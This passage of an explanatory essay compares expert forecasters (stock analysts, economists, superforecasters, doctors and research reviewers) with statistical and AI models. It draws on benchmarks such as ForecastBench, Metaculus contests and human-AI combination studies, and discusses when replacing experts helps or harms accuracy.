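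The interview result is weaker evidence than it seems against soft information, which helps stock analysts at short horizons. Clinicians and formulas usually worked from the same file, so the studies tested only which combined the facts better. A stock analyst can also bring facts that the model lacks. The files in the clinical studies could include interviewers' ratings, so a person had often gathered the evidence that the formula weighed. The best combined earnings forecasts divide the work in much the same way, with analysts gathering information and a model weighing it.

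### Economists' forecasts

Economists who forecast inflation and growth also make errors that a model can predict. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, gave a machine learning algorithm the survey forecasts and a large set of economic and financial data available at the time. They measured the predictable error as the gap between the algorithm's forecast and the survey forecast. This error was sizeable even for professional forecasters, who gave too much weight to their own judgment and too little to public information.

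Economists' forecast errors swung between optimism and pessimism with the business cycle, whereas stock analysts' early forecasts are usually too high. Subtracting an average error therefore helps less with economists' forecasts. A correction has to depend on where the economy is in the cycle, which Ham's earnings model identified poorly around the end of recessions.

Economists also have far fewer results to learn from. The United States has published about 320 quarterly GDP figures since 1947, while earnings studies use hundreds of thousands of forecasts. Showing that a model is slightly better than economists might take decades. Statistical agencies later revise their figures, so a fair test must use the numbers as first published.

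### Questions about world events

The record for general forecasting is changing faster. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are about data series, such as whether expected inflation will have risen by a given date. The other half come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

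The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In the original study, *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters beat the best language model. The gap was smaller a year later. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search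 for recent news.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the superforecasters in the human benchmark answered only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

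A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids most of these problems because its professionals and the AI bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The last column of the table converts each average score into a typical gap.

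| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

If the professionals gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the bots would typically have given it about 49% in the second quarter of 2025 and 59.8% in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

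Most of these questions resolve within months, and stock analysts are also strongest at short horizons. But the analysts' short-term lead over machines comes partly from private contact with managers. Metaculus professionals have no such access to the people who decide an election or an interest rate, so they and the machines can draw on the same public information.

### How much comes from copying the crowd?

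For ForecastBench questions taken from platforms, the tournament prompt shows competitors the crowd's forecast, which is the platform's price or average estimate from ten days before the forecasts are due. Language models soon made use of it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown, and that it repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

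Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the value of that using 423,396 forecasts from the benchmark. The scores below use the difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), where higher is better.

| Forecast on platform questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
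| The price, repeated unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the price. Even with it, they did worse than the price alone. Of 527 forecasters with enough results to test, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price before the correction, and those results deserve some weight because both had attracted attention before Dominus ran the test.

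The *Financial Times* saw similar dependence when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024. The system matched but did not beat market expectations, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market trackers, according to Good Judgment. Superforecasters did better than the market, partly by staying at 100% for a cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. One such call is weak evidence, since moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 when the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 when it doesn't.

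A system that forecasts less accurately than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than prices in busy prediction markets, but combining the two did better than the prices alone. Ball and Ghysels found the same for quarterly earnings.

### When a person has the last word

Although combined forecasts do well, people working with AI do not, on average, beat the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium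 one.

| Performance of the person and AI together | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

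One experiment in the collection shows the pattern using the same design for two tasks. On classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whether people know when to overrule the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves.

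These human-AI results are compatible with the gains from combined earnings forecasts because the two combine judgments differently. In more than 95% of the human-AI results, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. In a combined earnings forecast, analysts make their forecasts separately and an equation sets the weights from past errors. The evidence favours asking experts for their own estimates first and then combining them with a formula, as the clinical studies also suggest. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so there is little direct evidence on other ways to divide the work.

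The comparison with the better of the two is also somewhat harsh, because chance affects both scores and picking the higher one after the fact favours the score that benefited from luck. The experiments are old by the standards of AI, but stronger AI would make the last row of the table apply to more tasks, and in those cases giving a person the final say made the result worse than the AI's own.

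### Judging research without an outcome

An earnings forecast can be checked within months, but a research proposal may take years to produce results, and nobody finds out what the rejected ones would have produced. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety experiments. They had no results to check, so they had to use experts' opinions as the correct answers.

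Getting the experts to agree was difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four experts scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, estimated agreement between experts was 53%, barely above chance. Afterward, it rose to 68% on judgments the experts were highly confident in. Agreement was 77% on the 92 pairs of proposals that were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

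The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models, including some of the strongest on other tests, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking means little.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question, which matters most when both proposals address the same question.

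A test that treats expert judgment as the correct answer can show only that a model disagrees with experts, not that it is better than they are. If researchers had scored stock analysts this way, with the consensus as the correct answer, no model could have beaten the analysts, and the researchers would not have discovered that the consensus was too high.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) takes another approach, comparing AI proposals with human papers published after the models' training data end. That gives an observable result, but what researchers choose to study is not necessarily what was worth studying. Experts also judged the proposals that had no human counterpart, without knowing who had written them. They considered the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers equally far from the models' predictions. This is still expert opinion, but it suggests that the models'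 problem goes beyond unusual taste.

### Which features decide

The table compares earnings forecasting with three other professions on the features that seem to matter most. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Results | Evidence a machine can read | Information that people gather | Conflicts of interest | Effect of the forecast on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Quarterly, for thousands of companies | Accounts, filings, prices | Judgments of managers and industries | Strong | Some, as managers aim for the consensus |
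| Economists | Monthly or quarterly, for few economies | Official statistics, prices | Little | Usually weak | Strong, through government policy |
| Doctors predicting an illness | Days to years, for many patients | Records and scans, of uneven quality | Examinations and conversations | Vary with how doctors earn their pay | Strong, through treatment |
| Reviewers of research | Years, or never | The proposal | Experience of which methods work | Rivalries and friendships | Strong, as rejected projects produce no results |

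Frequent results matter most because they let a model learn and let outsiders check whether it has. Other researchers found the look-ahead bias in the random forest study because they could repeat the test on the same earnings. A field with one result every few years could keep using a flawed model for a long time.

Experts' conflicts of interest give a model an advantage only if it is trained on outcomes the experts don't determine. A model trained on actual earnings learns to correct for analysts' optimism, but one trained on reviewers' past scores would reproduce the biases from their rivalries and friendships along with their expertise.

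When people act on a forecast, the result stops being a fair test of it. If a central bank expects high inflation and raises interest rates in time, inflation stays low and the forecast looks wrong. Medical training data has the same problem. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of most patients and 20% of those with a certain condition, but intensive care cuts the second figure to 5%. If doctors send everyone with the condition to intensive care, a model trained on hospital records will associate the condition with a lower risk of death. Using that model to decide who needs intensive care would be dangerous, even though it accurately predicts deaths under the existing policy.

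Earnings react in a milder way, since managers who adjust profits to meet the consensus usually change them only slightly.

### The case for replacing the experts

An employer has reason to replace forecasters with software that is only as accurate as they are, because it is cheaper and faster. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), while an AI system can answer at once and take on any number of questions. Software can therefore forecast for people who could never have hired an expert, much as the cross-sectional regressions produced forecasts for companies that no analyst covered.

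AI forecasting systems are also improving faster than experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 thought AI would beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028. Several systems had matched those superforecasters by July. The professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, and his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems hold five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to people. He works with a company that makes such systems, but the leaderboard is public.

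Keeping an expert in charge as a safeguard may not help either. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that, where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, letting the person make the final decision led to a medium-sized loss in performance. An employer who knows this could reasonably remove the person from the forecast.

### The case for keeping them

Medicine gives the clearest reason to doubt that the earnings record applies to other expert forecasters. Formulas have matched clinicians' predictions since the 1950s, but there are still plenty of clinicians because prediction is only a small part of their work, which includes examining and treating patients and explaining their options. Stock analysts' clients also pay mostly for things other than earnings forecasts.

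Someone must also answer for a decision. A patient can complain about a doctor, and a regulator can discipline one, but neither has much recourse against a model whose forecast was wrong. In many settings the law requires a named person to decide, however accurate the software is. Such a rule keeps experts employed, but a doctor who always signs what the software recommends is responsible for decisions without influencing them.

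Accuracy is a third reason to keep experts when they have information the software lacks. With the bird photographs, the AI alone was less accurate than people but still raised their accuracy by nine points. The gain from combining the two is a reason to keep paying experts only while their information or mistakes differ from the software's.

Forecasts of world events also leave out some of the hardest questions that experts face. Alexander lists conditional questions among the open problems, such as how the result of an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one result will happen, so nobody can check the answer directly. Most advice to governments and companies takes this form, and it has the same weakness as research evaluation.

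### If the experts leave

Replacing experts can make the software that replaces them less accurate. When analysts no longer have private information, combining machine and analyst earnings forecasts loses most of its benefit and can even reduce accuracy for a while, because the equation still gives the analysts' forecasts as much weight as before.

In the invented example from earlier, the model alone had an MSE of 1,300 squared cents, and the combined forecast moved 86% of the way from the model's forecast to the analysts'. If the analysts lost their private information and only their noise remained, with a variance of 64, the old weight would add 0.86² × 64, or about 47, to the error. The combined forecast would then have an MSE of about 1,347, worse than the model alone. Retraining fixes this only after enough new results have arrived, which might take a year or two for quarterly earnings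 but could take a decade for five-year forecasts or research projects.

No single fund has much reason to keep paying brokers for research, since it can still buy the consensus forecast if it stops. If many funds stop paying, they may do some of the lost research themselves, but their analysts would have good reason to keep the findings private, so those findings would no longer reach the database that the models learn from.

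Prediction markets are exposed to the same problem. The market price, which raised ordinary models from 51.5 to 68.1 on the Brier Index, comes from traders, many of whom do their own research. If bots that copy the price replaced those traders, the price would increasingly reflect earlier prices. How close the markets are to this point is unknown, partly because the makers of the best systems don't publish their prompts. Without the prompts, a forecast that resembles the price could be a copy or an independent estimate.

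The Metaculus contest is somewhat reassuring, because the bots have caught up with the professionals even though the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from them. The bots rely on news that someone must still report, but they seem to need experts' probabilities much less than the ordinary models on ForecastBench do. Machines therefore depend on experts least where the facts are public, and most where only the expert gathers them, as when a doctor examines a patient or an analyst talks with a chief executive.

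### What to expect in other professions

Economic forecasting is similar enough to earnings forecasting to support some fairly specific predictions. Models that use economists' forecasts as one input should beat the average economist by modest margins, mainly by correcting predictable errors, and they should perform poorly at turning points. Claims of large gains deserve suspicion until someone repeats the test with the data as first published. The earnings record is not evidence that economists' private judgment will keep its value at short horizons, because economists have few private sources comparable to a company's managers.

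In medicine, formulas should match or beat doctors at predicting common outcomes from the same records. Combining the two should help most if doctors record their observations and their own estimate before they see the formula's estimate. Only a trial that compares patients' health with and without a formula can show that it should choose the treatment. Accuracy on past records is not enough, because treatment changes the outcome.

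The earnings record supports almost no prediction about whether machines will beat experts at evaluating research, because nobody has kept a record of research forecasts that would settle the question. Funders could start one by collecting dated probabilities from reviewers and models for outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether an experiment will produce its main result within two years or whether another team will reproduce it. They would also need to fund some proposals at random, including some that reviewers had rejected, because otherwise the record would cover only projects that reviewers liked.
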